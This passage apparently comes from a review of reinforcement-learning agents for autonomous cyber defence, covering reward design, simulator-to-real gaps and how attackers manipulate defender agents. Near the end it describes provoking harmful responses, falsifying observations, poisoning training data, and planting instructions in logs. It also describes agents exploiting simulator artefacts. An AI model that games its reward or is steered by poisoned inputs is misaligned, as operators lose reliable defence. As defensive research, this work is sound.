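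Hicks and colleagues connect this with Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once it becomes a target. An agent's average reward measures only how well it has optimised the reward function. They therefore recommend counting events in the simulated network, such as which hosts the attacker reached and where the defender acted. They also prefer sparse rewards, which are zero except in a few states that clearly match the goal, to dense rewards like CAGE 2's, which add up many penalties for different events.

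Much of the evidence for sparse rewards comes from experiments by Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis. Two of them also wrote the workshop's guidance, so it is not independent evidence.

### Five rewards in two gyms

Bates and colleagues compared five reward functions. In Yawning Titan, the agent received the following at each step:

- sparse positive: +1 if the attacker held no node, otherwise 0;
- sparse negative: −1 if the attacker held every node, otherwise 0;
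- sparse positive-negative: +1 if the attacker held no node, −1 if it held every node, otherwise 0;
- dense negative: −1 for each node the attacker held;
- complex dense negative: the same, with a further −0.5 for restoring a node, −0.25 for placing a decoy and −0.1 for doing nothing.

The networks were chains of 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 nodes. The attacker entered at a fixed point and attacked in 90% of steps, and its attacks never failed.

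In MiniCAGE, the attacker knew part of the network in advance and took the shortest path to the operational server. The complex dense reward was CAGE 2's own formula. The sparse positive reward was +1 while the attacker was still confined to the user subnet and had compromised nothing, and the sparse negative reward was −1 for an impact. MiniCAGE had no equivalent of the plain dense negative reward. For each combination of settings, the researchers trained 25 agents independently and tested each for 1,000 episodes of 100 steps.

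Scores from different reward functions are in different units, so the researchers needed a common measure. Their ground-truth score for step t is

Score(t) = max(m_intra(t), m_end(t)),

where m_intra is the number of compromised nodes partway through the step and m_end is the number at its end. If the attacker holds three nodes and the defender clears one before the step is over, the ground-truth score is 3, while an ordinary gym would record 2. Lower scores are better.

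To measure risk, they used conditional value at risk. If X is a result for which higher is better, and VaR_α is the value that marks off the lowest fraction α of results, then

CVaR_α(X) = E[X | X ≤ VaR_α(X)].

When the measure is the number of compromised nodes, higher results are worse, so the average covers the highest 5% instead. For an agent tested in 1,000 episodes, that is the mean of its 50 worst results.

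They also measured how steady the training was. Dispersion across time shows how much an agent's reward jumps about from one evaluation to the next. It is the interquartile range (the width of the middle half of the values) of those changes within a sliding window. Dispersion across runs shows how far agents trained in the same way end up from one another. It uses each run's mean reward Rᵢ over the last 20% of training:

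DR′ = IQR((Rᵢ − μ) / σ).

Dividing by σ removes the units, but if μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the same 25 runs, it also removes the size of the spread. Final rewards of 49, 50 and 51 would then give the same DR′ as 0, 50 and 100.

### What the agents learned

In Yawning Titan with decoys available, agents trained with the sparse positive-negative reward averaged 2.00 compromised nodes across all network sizes and turn orders, and those trained with the sparse positive reward averaged 2.69. The averages for the plain and complex dense rewards were 6.29 and 6.21. The sparse negative reward had the worst average, 10.29. As an agent improves, the attacker seldom holds the whole network, so this reward is almost always zero and gives the agent little more to learn from.

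The gap was widest in large networks. With 50 nodes and the attacker moving first in each step, all 25 sparse positive agents scored 0.90. This is the lowest and best possible score, because the attacker takes the entry node in 90% of steps before the defender can move. None of the 25 dense negative agents matched it, and they averaged 12.53.

The dense agents were probably not reward hacking. The dense negative reward is also at its maximum when the defender has cleared every node by the end of each step, so the policy that the sparse agents found would have been optimal for the dense agents too, but their training failed to find it. Someone who compared the two reward formulas beforehand would have had little reason to expect such different agents.

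Bates and colleagues tested whether the use of positive rewards explained their results. On ten nodes, they replaced the sparse rewards of +1 and 0 with 0 and −1, which leaves the best policy unchanged, and the agents did about as well when the turn order was fixed. A dense reward of +1 for each clean node worked no better than other dense rewards. But adding other constants to the rewards at first changed performance considerably. The researchers traced this to PPO, the training algorithm behind their main results, which limits the combined size of updates to the agent's policy and its estimate of future rewards. Shifting the rewards made the errors in the estimate so large that correcting them left too little of that limit for improving the policy. Most of the difference disappeared when the researchers limited the two kinds of update separately.

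The perfect score of 0.90 came from a policy that no organisation could use, because on a real network the constant restores would leave the machine's owner unable to use it. With the attacker moving first, the sparse positive agents restored a node at each of the 100 steps and collected the maximum reward of 100. The attacker did nothing in about ten of those steps, so about ten restores were unnecessary. The agent could not tell which, because the machine always looked clean by the next observation. According to the paper's abstract, sparse rewards lead to "sparing use of costly defensive actions", but here the complex dense agents, which were penalised for each restore, used fewer of them, about 81 per episode.

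### Who moves first

Real attackers and defenders do not take turns, so Bates and colleagues also varied the order of moves. When the defender moved first and could place decoys, the best possible score was 0. On 50 nodes, 23 of the 25 sparse positive agents achieved it, but the average over all 25 was 1.36, so the other two lost an average of about 17 nodes each. These two did much worse even though all 25 agents had the same reward, network, attacker and training program.

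In the random setting, the order of moves alternated from step to step and chance decided which side began the episode, so the attacker sometimes moved twice before the defender could respond. On 50 nodes, sparse positive agents trained and tested this way averaged 26.98 compromised nodes, compared with 0.90 under the fixed red-then-blue order. The sparse positive-negative agents averaged 18.04, and both sets of dense agents averaged above 31. The best sparse positive agent scored 0.94, so a good policy exists, but most training runs did not find it.

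The agents in the random setting had also trained in it, so the figure of 26.98 does not show how an agent trained under a fixed order would cope with an irregular attacker. The training algorithm also mattered: averaged over all network sizes, sparse positive agents under random order had 6.91 compromised nodes when trained with PPO and 1.42 when trained with DQN, another standard algorithm.

### A better average with a worse tail

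Bates and colleagues conclude that sparse positive rewards produce more effective and less risky agents. Their results for Yawning Titan support this, but those for MiniCAGE, the more realistic of the two gyms, do not.

| Reward in MiniCAGE | Mean compromised hosts | Mean over the worst 5% | Impacts per episode | Restores per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse positive | 1.29 | 3.11 | 0.28 | 66 |
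| Sparse positive-negative | 1.35 | 2.93 | 2.56 | 75 |
| Sparse negative | 2.77 | 3.64 | 4.93 | 29 |
| CAGE 2 default | 1.41 | 2.02 | 0.03 | 86 |

The sparse positive agents have the best mean by a small margin, but their 95% confidence interval overlaps with that of the default agents (1.24 to 1.34, against 1.31 to 1.51). In the worst 5% of cases, they lose about 50% more hosts than the default agents. They also allow roughly nine times as many impacts on the operational server, the main event they are meant to prevent. Their training was less repeatable by the paper's measure, with a DR′ of 0.46 against 0.31.

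The number of impacts is also hard to predict from the reward function. Sparse positive-negative agents lost a point for each impact, yet they had 2.56 impacts per episode, compared with 0.28 for sparse positive agents, which were not penalised for impacts. Sparse negative agents, whose reward depended only on impacts, had the most.

The paper's counts of where the attacker gained privileged access, meaning full control of a machine, help explain the tail. Against the default agents, the attacker gained this access 8.12 times per episode on the operational server and 21.80 times on enterprise hosts, but these agents almost always stopped it before an impact. The sparse positive agents kept the attacker among the user machines, and it gained privileged access to the operational server only 0.33 times per episode. When it did, an impact usually followed. The sparse positive agents may have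 had too little practice with an attacker so close to the target.

In an appendix, Bates and colleagues report that under CAGE 2's own scoring, the sparse positive agents do better than the default agents in a typical episode (a median of −0.97 per step against −1.09) but worse on average (−1.37 against −0.99), because a few episodes go very badly. They suggest that better-tuned training might fix this. They also suggest that the best way to protect the operational server may be to sacrifice enterprise hosts and keep the attacker busy there, but they regard this as untenable on a real network.

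Which agent is preferable depends on how much harm an impact does. Excluding user machines, the sparse positive agents prevent about 28 more privileged accesses per episode than the default agents, but allow an average of a quarter more of an impact. The default agents are preferable if one impact is worse than about 113 such accesses. That could well be true if the operational server runs a water treatment plant, but probably not if it prints delivery notes. The ground-truth score cannot show which agent is preferable because it counts a receptionist's computer and the operational server as one host each.

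About 63 of the sparse positive agents' 66 restores per episode were of user machines. This disrupts the company's servers less than the default agents' 57 restores of enterprise hosts, but a receptionist whose computer went back to its saved copy in most steps could not do any work.

It is also unclear how well sparse rewards would work on large networks. Bates and colleagues note that sparse rewards work partly because each episode starts with a clean or nearly clean network, so the agent earns the reward from the start. Suppose a company has 10,000 laptops, each with an independent one in 5,000 chance of being infected at any moment. All of them would be clean only about 14% of the time, and a trainer using real data could not be sure when. The agent would also receive a reward of zero whether one laptop was infected or a thousand.

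### Changing the priorities after training

Any reward function fixes a balance between goals before the agent goes to work. An organisation may later want a different balance, for example when it learns that an intruder is after customer records. Mujtaba and colleagues therefore leave the trained policy as it is and mix it with another policy each time the agent acts:

π(a | o) = (1 − α) π_RL(a | o) + α π_align(a | o).

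Here π_RL(a | o) is the probability that the trained policy takes action a after observation o, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that operators can change without retraining. The alignment policy, π_align, scores each action by its effect on confidentiality (keeping data secret), integrity (keeping data unaltered) or availability (keeping services running). It then gives each action a probability proportional to e^(−d), where d is the distance between the action's score and the best attainable score.

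Suppose the agent can restore either the operational server or the customer database, and the trained policy chooses the server with probability 0.9 and the database with probability 0.1. The operators care about confidentiality, so restoring the database achieves the ideal score and has a distance of 0, while restoring the operational server has a distance of 1. The alignment policy gives the database a probability of 1 / (1 + e^(−1)) = 0.73 and the operational server 0.27. With α = 0.5, the mixed policy restores the database with probability 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.73, or about 0.42. If the agent always takes the most likely action instead of sampling one, it still restores the operational server at α = 0.5 and switches to the database only when α exceeds about 0.63.

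The scale of the scores matters too. The smallest network in the experiments has 178 actions. If one is ideal and the other 177 are at a distance of 1, the alignment policy chooses the ideal action 1.5% of the time. At a distance of 10, it does so 99% of the time. The designer's choice of scale can have as much influence as α, and it is as easy to get wrong as the numbers in a reward function.

Mujtaba and colleagues tested the method on versions of CAGE 2 with 16, 31, 46 and 61 hosts. They added a total of 3 to 12 authentication, database and front-end servers and deliberately left them out of the reward. They also tried an adaptive rule that sets α to 1 when the agent sees that the attacker has hit one of the servers relevant to the chosen goal, and to 0 otherwise. For comparison, they trained other agents with a reward that included a bonus for protecting those servers. The table gives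 results for the confidentiality goal against an attacker that wanders through the network looking for the added servers. Server loss is a weighted measure of successful attacks on them, with confidentiality making up 60%.

| Defender | Reward, 16 hosts | Server loss, 16 hosts | Reward, 61 hosts | Server loss, 61 hosts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained policy alone | −588 | 0.61 | −2,358 | 0.61 |
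| Mixed, α = 0.5 | −991 | 0.29 | −4,560 | 0.31 |
| Alignment policy alone, α = 1 | −3,648 | 0.27 | −16,992 | 0.31 |
| Adaptive α | −970 | 0.28 | −4,332 | 0.32 |
| Retrained with a large bonus | −723 | 0.27 | −4,028 | 0.35 |
| Monitoring only | −3,199 | 0.61 | −9,248 | 0.63 |

The trained policy protected the added servers no better than a defender that only watched, as one would expect from a reward that ignored them. Mixing in the alignment policy roughly halved the server loss at both sizes, but it also greatly reduced the reward. With α = 1 the agent scored worse than the defender that took no action, by 449 points on 16 hosts. Restoring can account for at most 200 of those points in a 200-step episode, so the agent must also have allowed more damage in the rest of the network.

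On 16 hosts, retraining with the bonus gave better results than mixing. Mujtaba and colleagues report that retraining collapsed on larger networks, where the share of steps in which the agent chose an action serving confidentiality fell from 90% to 6%. For confidentiality, however, the retrained agents apparently protected the servers with far fewer actions, since their server loss of 0.35 was close to the adaptive agent's 0.32 and their reward was slightly better. For availability, retraining did collapse, as server loss on 61 hosts was no lower than under the original policy.

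The availability goal also caused problems for the adaptive rule because it covers all three kinds of added server. On 16 hosts, the adaptive agent's reward was −1,842, about three times the trained policy's penalty. On 61 hosts it was −17,074, about seven times the trained policy's penalty and much worse than the −9,248 of the defender that only watched. The adaptive agent did reduce the server loss to 0.08. The paper describes the trade-off between reward and alignment as independent of scale, but these figures suggest that it depends on scale for the availability goal.

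The method did much better against attackers that directly targeted the added servers, although the agents had never trained against such attackers. On 61 hosts, the adaptive agent with the confidentiality goal cut the server loss from 0.88 to 0.18, while its reward fell only from −1,083 to −1,319. Against an attacker that ignored those servers, the adaptive rule lowered the reward on 16 hosts only slightly, from −729 to −731.

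The adaptive rule reacts only after an attack has succeeded. If the attacker takes a server at one step, the agent detects it at the next. Mujtaba and colleagues suggest having the rule respond to earlier warning signs instead. Mixing the trained policy with the alignment policy also cannot rule out an action unless α is 1. If the trained policy would take a harmful action with probability 0.4, then at α = 0.5 the mixed policy still takes it with a probability of at least 0.2, however low the alignment policy scores it.

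## The gap between the training network and the real one

Even a well-chosen reward function can only score what happens in the training environment, which is almost always an imitation of a real network. Developers avoid training on live networks because an untrained agent would do harm, real attacks are too rare to learn from, and nobody can reset a company's network after each attempt.

Training on a realistic copy of the network avoids those problems but takes too long. Suppose an agent needs 100,000 episodes of 100 steps, and each step takes a minute because real machines have to be scanned or rebuilt. Training would take 10 million minutes, or about 19 years. Even with 100 copies of the network running in parallel, it would take about ten weeks. A simulator that runs 1,000 steps a second would finish in under three hours, because restoring a simulated machine only changes a few values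 in memory.

Training an agent quickly in simulation leaves a sim-to-real gap, the difference between the network it trained on and the one it must defend. Hicks and colleagues divide this gap into two parts. The virtualisation gap is the difference between the real network, including its users and attackers, and the imitation of it. The modelling gap comes from turning network defence into the observations, actions, time steps and rewards that reinforcement learning needs. An agent trained on the real network, with real staff and attackers, would have no virtualisation gap, but it would still have a modelling gap because its developers would have to decide which log entries it receives and how often it may act.

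This framework rests on expert judgement from a workshop. Participants answered set questions on a shared online whiteboard and discussed their answers, and the organisers then looked for recurring themes. Nobody measured how much each part of the gap contributes to failures, so the framework is more useful for finding where surprising behaviour might come from than for estimating how likely it is.

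### Artefacts, missing users and scripted attackers

A simulator artefact is a regularity that exists only because of how someone wrote the simulator. Training reinforces any behaviour that raises the score, whether it depends on an artefact or on something true of real networks. Suppose simulated malware always waits three steps on a new machine before it spreads. An agent can learn to ignore an infected machine for two steps, deal with something else, and clean it on the third. This barely lowers its score in the simulator, but real malware that spreads within seconds will have reached other machines before the agent acts. An observer who didn't know about the three-step delay would not understand why the agent waited.

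Hicks and colleagues therefore want developers to check a simple simulator against real software running on virtual machines. They recommend NASimEmu, which pairs a simulator with an emulator behind a single interface, so the same agent can run in both. The most widely used version of CybORG, the one behind CAGE 2, has no emulator to check against. The developers of Cyberwheel, a newer environment, listed the missing emulator among six problems that led them to build it. The others included a network layout that was hard to change and inadequate attacker behaviour.

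An agent trained in a simulation without ordinary users can learn to disrupt them. If nobody in the simulation needs the file server, the agent can protect it perfectly by blocking every connection to it. A penalty for each block would reduce the number of blocks, but it would not show the agent which connections people need. Simulated users with very regular habits can also mislead the agent. If they never log in at weekends, the agent may learn to treat a weekend login as an attack and disconnect employees who work on a Sunday.

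The workshop recommended basing simulated users on real logs where possible and including harmless anomalies. Cambridge Consultants built a traffic-generating bot of this kind for Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence (ARCD), a British military research programme. The bot imitates three military personas with adjustable email habits, web use and working hours, according to the *ARCD Track 1 Newsletter* (2025) from Frazer-Nash, the engineering consultancy that led the work on agents. This is clearly better than an empty network, but three personas cannot cover the odd things that a staff of several thousand will do in a year.

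Training against an attacker with one fixed strategy gives an agent narrower skills than its score suggests. CAGE 2's B-Line attacker takes the fastest route to the operational server, following nearly the same path each time, while its Meander attacker explores the network. An agent trained only against B-Line can score well by guarding that path while neglecting the rest of the network.

King, Bowman and Huang (2025), in *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, describe a failure of this sort in an agent from Cardiff that chooses between expert policies for different attackers. Against a slower, meandering attacker, it chose the policy meant for another attacker, B-Line, and did very badly. Their own agent, which uses one policy throughout, did about as well as before or slightly better. Switching between specialist policies is risky because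 misjudging the attacker changes every later action as well. Across unseen attackers generally, however, King and colleagues found that their agents performed about as well as the Cardiff agent had in earlier tests, so using a single policy did not solve the problem in general.

### Turning a network into observations and actions

Some environments give the agent information that no real monitoring tool could supply, such as a value showing whether each machine is compromised. Workshop participants called these "magic" observations. An agent can learn to restore a machine whenever this value is 1, and in training every such restore is justified. On a real network, developers would have to take this value from a detection tool. With the detector described earlier, for which about one alarm in a hundred is genuine, the same policy would restore about 99 healthy machines for every infected one.

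An observation can also contain too little. CAGE 2's four bits per machine leave out details that an analyst would find in the logs. Cyberwheel avoids both problems by building its observations from the output of existing detection tools. But Hicks and colleagues warn that adding irrelevant and highly variable inputs makes learning harder and gives an attacker more to manipulate.

Developers must also translate each of the agent's actions into real commands. The simulator may offer a single action called "block", while a firewall needs an address, a port, a direction and a duration. If a developer makes "block" apply to a whole address range instead of one address, the agent will cause disruption that it never encountered in training. Very detailed actions would leave fewer of these choices to developers, but the agent would take longer to learn them.

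An agent may also choose actions that make no sense at that moment, such as restoring a machine that is already switched off. In a simulator this often does nothing, so the agent has little reason to avoid it. On a real network, the command might wait in a queue and wipe the machine when its owner turns it on the next morning. Hicks and colleagues recommend masking, which removes impossible actions from the agent's options. The mask must rely only on information that the real network can provide.

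### Actions that take no time

In many training gyms, a restore is complete by the next step. Suppose that on the real network it takes 30 minutes and the agent acts once a minute. One minute after ordering a restore, the agent observes that the machine is still infected. If its policy has no memory, it orders another restore, and if each order restarts the process, the restore never finishes. Training would not reveal this problem because the simulated machine was always clean by the next step. Developers who anticipated the delay could solve the problem by adding "restore in progress" to the observation.

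The length of a step also affects how far ahead an agent plans. An agent that discounts later rewards by a factor of γ per step usually plans about 1 / (1 − γ) steps ahead. With γ = 0.99 that is 100 steps, or an hour and forty minutes at one step a minute. If an operator runs the trained policy at one step a second to get faster responses, the trade-offs it learned cover only the next 100 seconds. Many training environments also end each episode after a fixed number of steps, but some attackers enter a network months or years before they do any damage. An agent trained on short episodes never experiences the benefit of removing such an intruder early.

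Hicks and colleagues mention R3ACE, an alternative to the turn-taking whose effects Bates and colleagues measured. Two of the workshop paper's authors helped to write R3ACE. Its events happen in continuous time, so actions can overlap and differ in length. Its developers have demonstrated it only on a very small problem, and the workshop paper treats the handling of time as unsolved.

### Moving to a network the agent has never met

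Many agents fail at even the simplest transfer, to a new layout within the same simulator, because of how they receive their observations. A standard neural network for CAGE 2 has one input for each of the 52 bits, and the weights on inputs 33 to 36 apply only to the ninth machine. If the company adds a fourteenth machine, the agent has no input for it. If two machines change places in the list, the agent treats each as the other. *Structural Generalization in Autonomous Cyber Incident Response with Message-Passing Neural Networks* (Nyberg and Johnson, 2024) describes earlier work in which researchers made three variants of CAGE 2 and had to train a separate agent for each. It adds that a high-scoring competition agent relied on rules written for that scenario, which someone would have to rewrite for any other.

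Graph neural networks avoid this by applying the same calculation to every machine. In a simple version, each machine v has a list of numbers h_v that describes it, and in each round the network replaces this with

h_v′ = f(h_v, Σ g(h_u)),

where the sum covers every machine u connected to v, and f and g are functions learned in training. After two rounds, a server's numbers reflect alerts up to two connections away. Since f and g are the same everywhere, the policy can run on 13 machines or 1,300. Attention-based policies replace the plain sum with a weighted one and calculate the weights from the machines' own descriptions.

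A policy that can run on a larger network may still defend it badly. Suppose an agent adds up the alerts from each server's neighbours, and each machine gives a false alert 1% of the time. If every server had five neighbours in training, the total was almost always zero, and it reached three only when an attacker had taken most of the neighbours. A real server with 300 neighbours would have a total of about three on an ordinary day, and the agent might respond as if to a major attack. Averaging the alerts would prevent this, but a single infected neighbour among 300 would then barely change the result.

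*Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks* tested its agent in CAGE 4, a later competition scenario in which several agents defend segments of different sizes and layouts. The agent compresses a segment's state into a fixed-length summary and chooses from a fixed set of actions. The software then picks the machine to act on, using only intrusion-detection data that a real network would have. Copies of one trained agent defended different segments without retraining, and the paper reports better defence and greater efficiency. These results are encouraging but limited, because all the segments belonged to the same simulated scenario. The paper also cites the agents' shared architecture as evidence of generalisation, but this shows only that the agent can run on any segment.

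Agents without such architectures did worse. *An Attentive Graph Agent for Topology-Adaptive Cyber Defence* (2025) cites earlier tests in CAGE 2 in which performance fell considerably when researchers changed the attackers and some features of the network, even though its size and layout stayed the same.

In an ARCD project on a simulated ship's control system, BMT and Applied Data Science Partners compared several ways of preparing an agent for unfamiliar tasks. According to Frazer-Nash, a method that trains the agent to predict its own future internal representations coped better with new tasks than standard PPO. Agents with attention or a form of memory did not show the same robustness when the scenario changed suddenly. However, the prediction method often needed more data than standard training to learn a new task fully.

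Another ARCD project moved agents from a nine-node network to a 50-node one, where they won 88.4% of their games. Each agent defends its own part of the network and exchanges beliefs with others, which may explain why the design scales well. The result dates from January 2024, and Frazer-Nash calls it indicative. Without the win rate of agents trained on 50 nodes from the start, we can't tell how much the move reduced the agents' win rate.

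### From a simulator to running software

Moving an agent from a simulator to an emulated network tests far more of the gap. Miles's *AI vs. AI* describes CAESAR, an environment designed for this move. Its simulator and emulator are closely matched, and both use actions based on real tools. In the emulator, the defender sends commands through Elastic's security software, and the attacker uses Cobalt Strike, a commercial tool for imitating attacks. Training in the simulator was more than 1,000 times faster than in a real system. Miles reports a first successful transfer of agents into emulation but gives no score, so it is unclear whether the agents defended as well as they had in simulation.

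ARCD's main transfer experiment used two environments that QinetiQ, a British defence company, had developed for the programme. PrimAITE is a simulator that represents connections, addresses, ports, traffic, operating systems and services. PalisAIDE is the programme's most realistic environment, which Frazer-Nash's newsletter describes as a full virtual cyber range in the cloud. Imaginary Yak, an emulator, is between the two in realism, and an earlier project had transferred agents to it from PrimAITE.

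According to QinetiQ's *Rising cyber threats and workforce gaps*, both main environments represented the same kind of military communication network, with two types of attacker, a range of users and four mission objectives. Other companies trained agents in PrimAITE, QinetiQ evaluated them independently, and the best performer moved to PalisAIDE. The move exposed differences in how the environments were configured, and QinetiQ concluded that more varied training could make future agents more robust. It published no figures for how much performance changed. A 2025 NATO paper by J. Short also covers the transfer. According to Hicks and colleagues' summary, the paper reports some success after significant engineering effort to deal with various sim-to-real problems.

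These mismatches arose even though one company oversaw both environments and based them on the same scenario. An ordinary company's network has old equipment and incomplete records, so a simulator of it would probably differ from the real network much more.

Choosing the best performer in the simulator may also have made the transfer harder. Suppose ten agents are equally good at defence and differ only in how much they gain from the simulator's artefacts. The agent with the highest score gains the most from them, so its performance will fall furthest when it leaves the simulator. Also testing a lower-scoring agent in the realistic environment would help to show whether this had happened, although each extra evaluation there takes time.

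ARCD went further when BMT deployed trained agents on a realistic proxy for the system that manages a Royal Navy ship's platform. The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory had built middleware for the agents to work through, which was meant to reduce sim-to-real problems. Evaluators must also check the middleware, since an error there could send a sound decision to the wrong machine. Frazer-Nash's *Realising the potential of autonomous cyber defence* (2025) calls the deployment a world first for a representative military industrial control system, which is the company's own claim.

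### Exact imitation or varied training

Developers could respond to these failures by making the training environment more realistic, or by training on many different environments so that the agent cannot depend on the details of any one. With the first approach, they search for the policy π with the highest score J(π, θ₀) on a single model θ₀ of the network, while with the second they search for the policy with the highest average score E[J(π, θ)] over a range of possible networks θ.

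Suppose an agent trained on an exact imitation of the real network scores 100 if the imitation is right and 20 if it is wrong, while an agent trained on varied networks scores 80 either way. The first agent is better on average only if the probability that the imitation is right is above 0.75. A probability that high is plausible for a ship's control system that rarely changes. For an office network where people install software every week, the imitation may well be wrong within two months.

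Some experiments support training agents on varied networks and against varied attackers. Miles reports that Trustworthy AI used GPT-4 to create 80 networks averaging 24 computers each, and that its defenders did better on unfamiliar networks as the number of training networks increased. Frazer-Nash says 60 of the networks were used for training and 20 for testing. But GPT-4 produced both groups, so the test networks may resemble the training networks in ways that a real organisation's network would not. King and colleagues also found that an agent trained only against the attacker Meander did worse against Meander than one also trained against a second attacker, B-Line. The difference was small, but it is surprising because one would expect the agent that specialised in Meander to do better.

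Varying the training networks does not help if they all lack the same feature. If none of 10,000 simulated networks contains a service that depends on another machine, the agent will not learn to protect that dependency. Developers need to model the kinds of cause and effect that exist in the real network, and vary the details they cannot know, such as the number of machines or the time a restore takes. This is compatible with the workshop's advice to begin with the smallest problem that keeps the essential decisions and their causes, check it against real software, and add complexity gradually. The workshop was also wary of purpose-built simulators of medium realism, which may be complicated without being accurate.

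More efficient learning could shorten training in realistic environments. In one ARCD project, Decision Lab trained an agent that learns its own predictive model of the environment and can practise inside that model. It performed about as well as an earlier agent with about 20% of the training iterations. This fivefold reduction is useful but small beside the thousandfold difference in speed that Miles reports, so most training will probably stay in simulators, with emulators used for checking and final adjustment.

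### What remains untested on live networks

ARCD's agents have run on physical equipment, including a small robot under a real cyber attack and a drone system in early field trials. But no published experiment appears to have let a learning agent control responses on a live production network, where people depend on the machines and real intruders may arrive at any time. Companies or governments may have run such trials privately.

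No one knows how often autonomous cyber-defence agents would interrupt legitimate work when responding to several months of real false alarms. It is also unknown whether an agent that outperforms another in a simulator would still do so on a real network, or how quickly its performance would decline as staff replaced machines and changed software. A short live trial would help estimate how often the interruptions happen, because false alarms occur every day. It would show much less about how well an agent defends the network, since there might be no serious intrusion during the trial, and two agents tested one after the other would face different attackers.

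ARCD ended in March 2025. Frazer-Nash's *New contract award to extend UK Defence Cyber research* (2025) announced a two-year successor, which will develop cyber situational awareness for human users and possibly for future teams of people and AI. This could give later agents better observations, but it would not test their responses on a live network.

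## Attackers and other agents that change the defender's behaviour

An attacker can choose the changes to a network that will hurt its defending agent most. Staff also make the network less like the one the agent trained on when they replace machines or change software, but they don't choose those changes to harm the agent. Suppose an agent responds well in 999 situations out of 1,000 and badly in the remaining one. If each test attack reaches one situation at random, the agent has a 90% chance of passing 100 tests without a mistake. But an attacker who has found the bad situation can bring it about every time.

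Let J(π, ρ) be the score of a defending policy π against an attacking policy ρ. Tests against known attackers measure the average of J(π, ρ) over a short list of attacking policies. An attacker who studies the defender looks for the ρ that makes J(π, ρ) as low as possible. This minimum is at most the worst score in the tests, and can be far lower.

In *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment*, Kiely, Bowman and colleagues (2023) analysed the agents submitted to CAGE 2 and found that a defender's strategy varied with the attacker's. A log of a defender's responses to the B-Line attacker is therefore a poor guide to how it will respond to other attackers.

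### Attackers trained against a particular defender

*Trident* (Masukawa, Bryant and colleagues, 2026) trained attackers against fixed defenders in Cyberwheel and in CAGE 4, the competition scenario with several defending agents. A small language model reads a summary of earlier attacks and proposes a strategy, which a second model turns into a program. The program attacks the defender in the simulator, and training makes the more successful strategies more likely. Each defender faced an attacker trained specifically against it. For comparison, the researchers trained other attackers with PPO, an ordinary reinforcement learning method. The table gives the defenders' average scores in CAGE 4, where lower is worse.

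| Defender | Default attacker | PPO attacker | Language-model attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph neural network | −202 | −311 | −2,084 |
| H-MARL Expert | −133 | −272 | −850 |
| Second H-MARL version | −941 | −315 | −2,242 |
| Independent PPO agents | −171 | −262 | −1,717 |

The language-model attacker increased the four defenders' losses by an average of 628%. Defenders with small initial losses affect that average most, and the combined loss rose by about 376%. In Cyberwheel, the language-model attacker reduced the defender's reward from 4,575 to 36, but the ordinary PPO attacker did slightly better, reducing it to −66.

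An attacker may not need to study the defender to do this much damage. Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026), in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, wrote an attacker by hand, without training it against any defender. It has the same actions as the default attacker but takes control of machines faster, returns to those it already controls and spends more of its time disrupting services there. It multiplied the losses of two widely used defenders, KEEP and H-MARL Expert, by about six. H-MARL Expert scored −843, almost the same as against the attacker that Masukawa and colleagues had trained specially for it. KEEP scored −1,116, while the graph-network defender in the table, apparently the same design, fell to −2,084 against its specially trained attacker. Training against the particular defender seems to have made the attacker much more damaging to the graph-network design, but hardly more damaging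 to H-MARL Expert.

Some of these losses come from a more destructive attacker rather than a worse response by the agent. If an intruder who holds one server disrupts its services twice as often, the score falls even when the agent behaves as before.

The trained attackers could practise on an exact copy of the defender, which real attackers may not be able to do. A criminal could buy a copy if the defender is a commercial product. An attacker facing an agent built for a single organisation would have to learn from its responses to real intrusions, and each attempt might expose him.

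### False readings and provoked responses

An attacker can mislead an agent by falsifying what its sensors report. If he controls a machine, he may also control the logs it sends. *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, describes attacks in which small changes to an agent's observations lead it into bad actions, or even into a policy that the attacker has chosen. (Agents that read text have a further weakness, since a log entry can contain instructions.)

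Many experiments of this sort let the attacker write directly into the agent's inputs. *Network Environment Design for Autonomous Cyberdefense* (2021) calls the assumptions in many such papers unrealistic and argues that attackers are more likely to shape the agent's observations through their behaviour on the network, or to interfere with its commands.

An attacker can provoke a harmful response without falsifying anything. Suppose an agent isolates any server that raises an alarm. An attacker can then stop the billing server without breaking into it, by causing a burst of suspicious activity that sets off the alarm. If the agent instead restores the server, which takes 30 minutes each time, 48 well-spaced alarms will keep it down for a day. Better detection would not prevent this, since the suspicious activity really happened. Zhang, Goel and Ahmad describe a related tactic in *Explainable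 Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, in which attackers disturb monitoring data so that automated defences overreact to harmless behaviour.

An attacker can also distract the defender or avoid detection. In *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees*, Potteiger, Samaddar and Koutsoukos (2026) gave the attacker in CAGE 2 two new abilities. It could flood a machine's services, which might draw the defender away from the real intrusion, and it could use a stealthy exploit that monitoring detects 10% of the time instead of 95%. If an attacker needs two exploits to reach its target, and monitoring detects each independently, it arrives undetected 0.25% of the time with the ordinary exploit and 81% of the time with the stealthy one. A defender that had learned to wait for an alert would therefore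 usually respond too late to the stealthy exploit.

The researchers first trained attackers to use the new abilities, then retrained the defenders against those attackers. The retrained defenders did significantly better against the new attacks and remained robust against the original attackers. However, the researchers had to think of the new abilities themselves, and retraining gives no assurance that the defenders can handle an ability they left out.

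An attacker can mislead a defender purely through its own actions. The clearest figure for this effect comes from Meijer's master's thesis, *The Art of Digital Deception* (2024). Meijer trained such an attacker in the CybORG simulator, and the defender's ability to protect the operational server fell by over 40% compared with its performance against the simulator's scripted attackers. Meijer tested only one trained defender, so the figure is a rough indication.

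### Tampering with what the agent learns

An attacker can also corrupt the training data of an agent that continues to learn after deployment. Han, Rubinstein and colleagues tested this in *Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Defence in Software-Defined Networking* (2018), using an agent that could isolate machines, reconnect them or move a critical server. When the attacker flipped the sign of a fraction of the rewards, such as 5%, the agent only took longer to learn. Giving the agent false readings about which machines were compromised worked better for the attacker.

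After each step the agent records an experience (s, a, s′, r), made up of the old state, its action, the new state and the reward. The attacker changes s′ to s′ + δ by reporting a healthy machine as compromised and a compromised one as healthy. He chooses the machines for which

Q(s′ + δ, a′)

is lowest, where a′ is the action the agent would otherwise take next and Q is its estimate of the total future reward from that action. The agent then learns from a situation in which its best action looks as bad as the attacker can make it.

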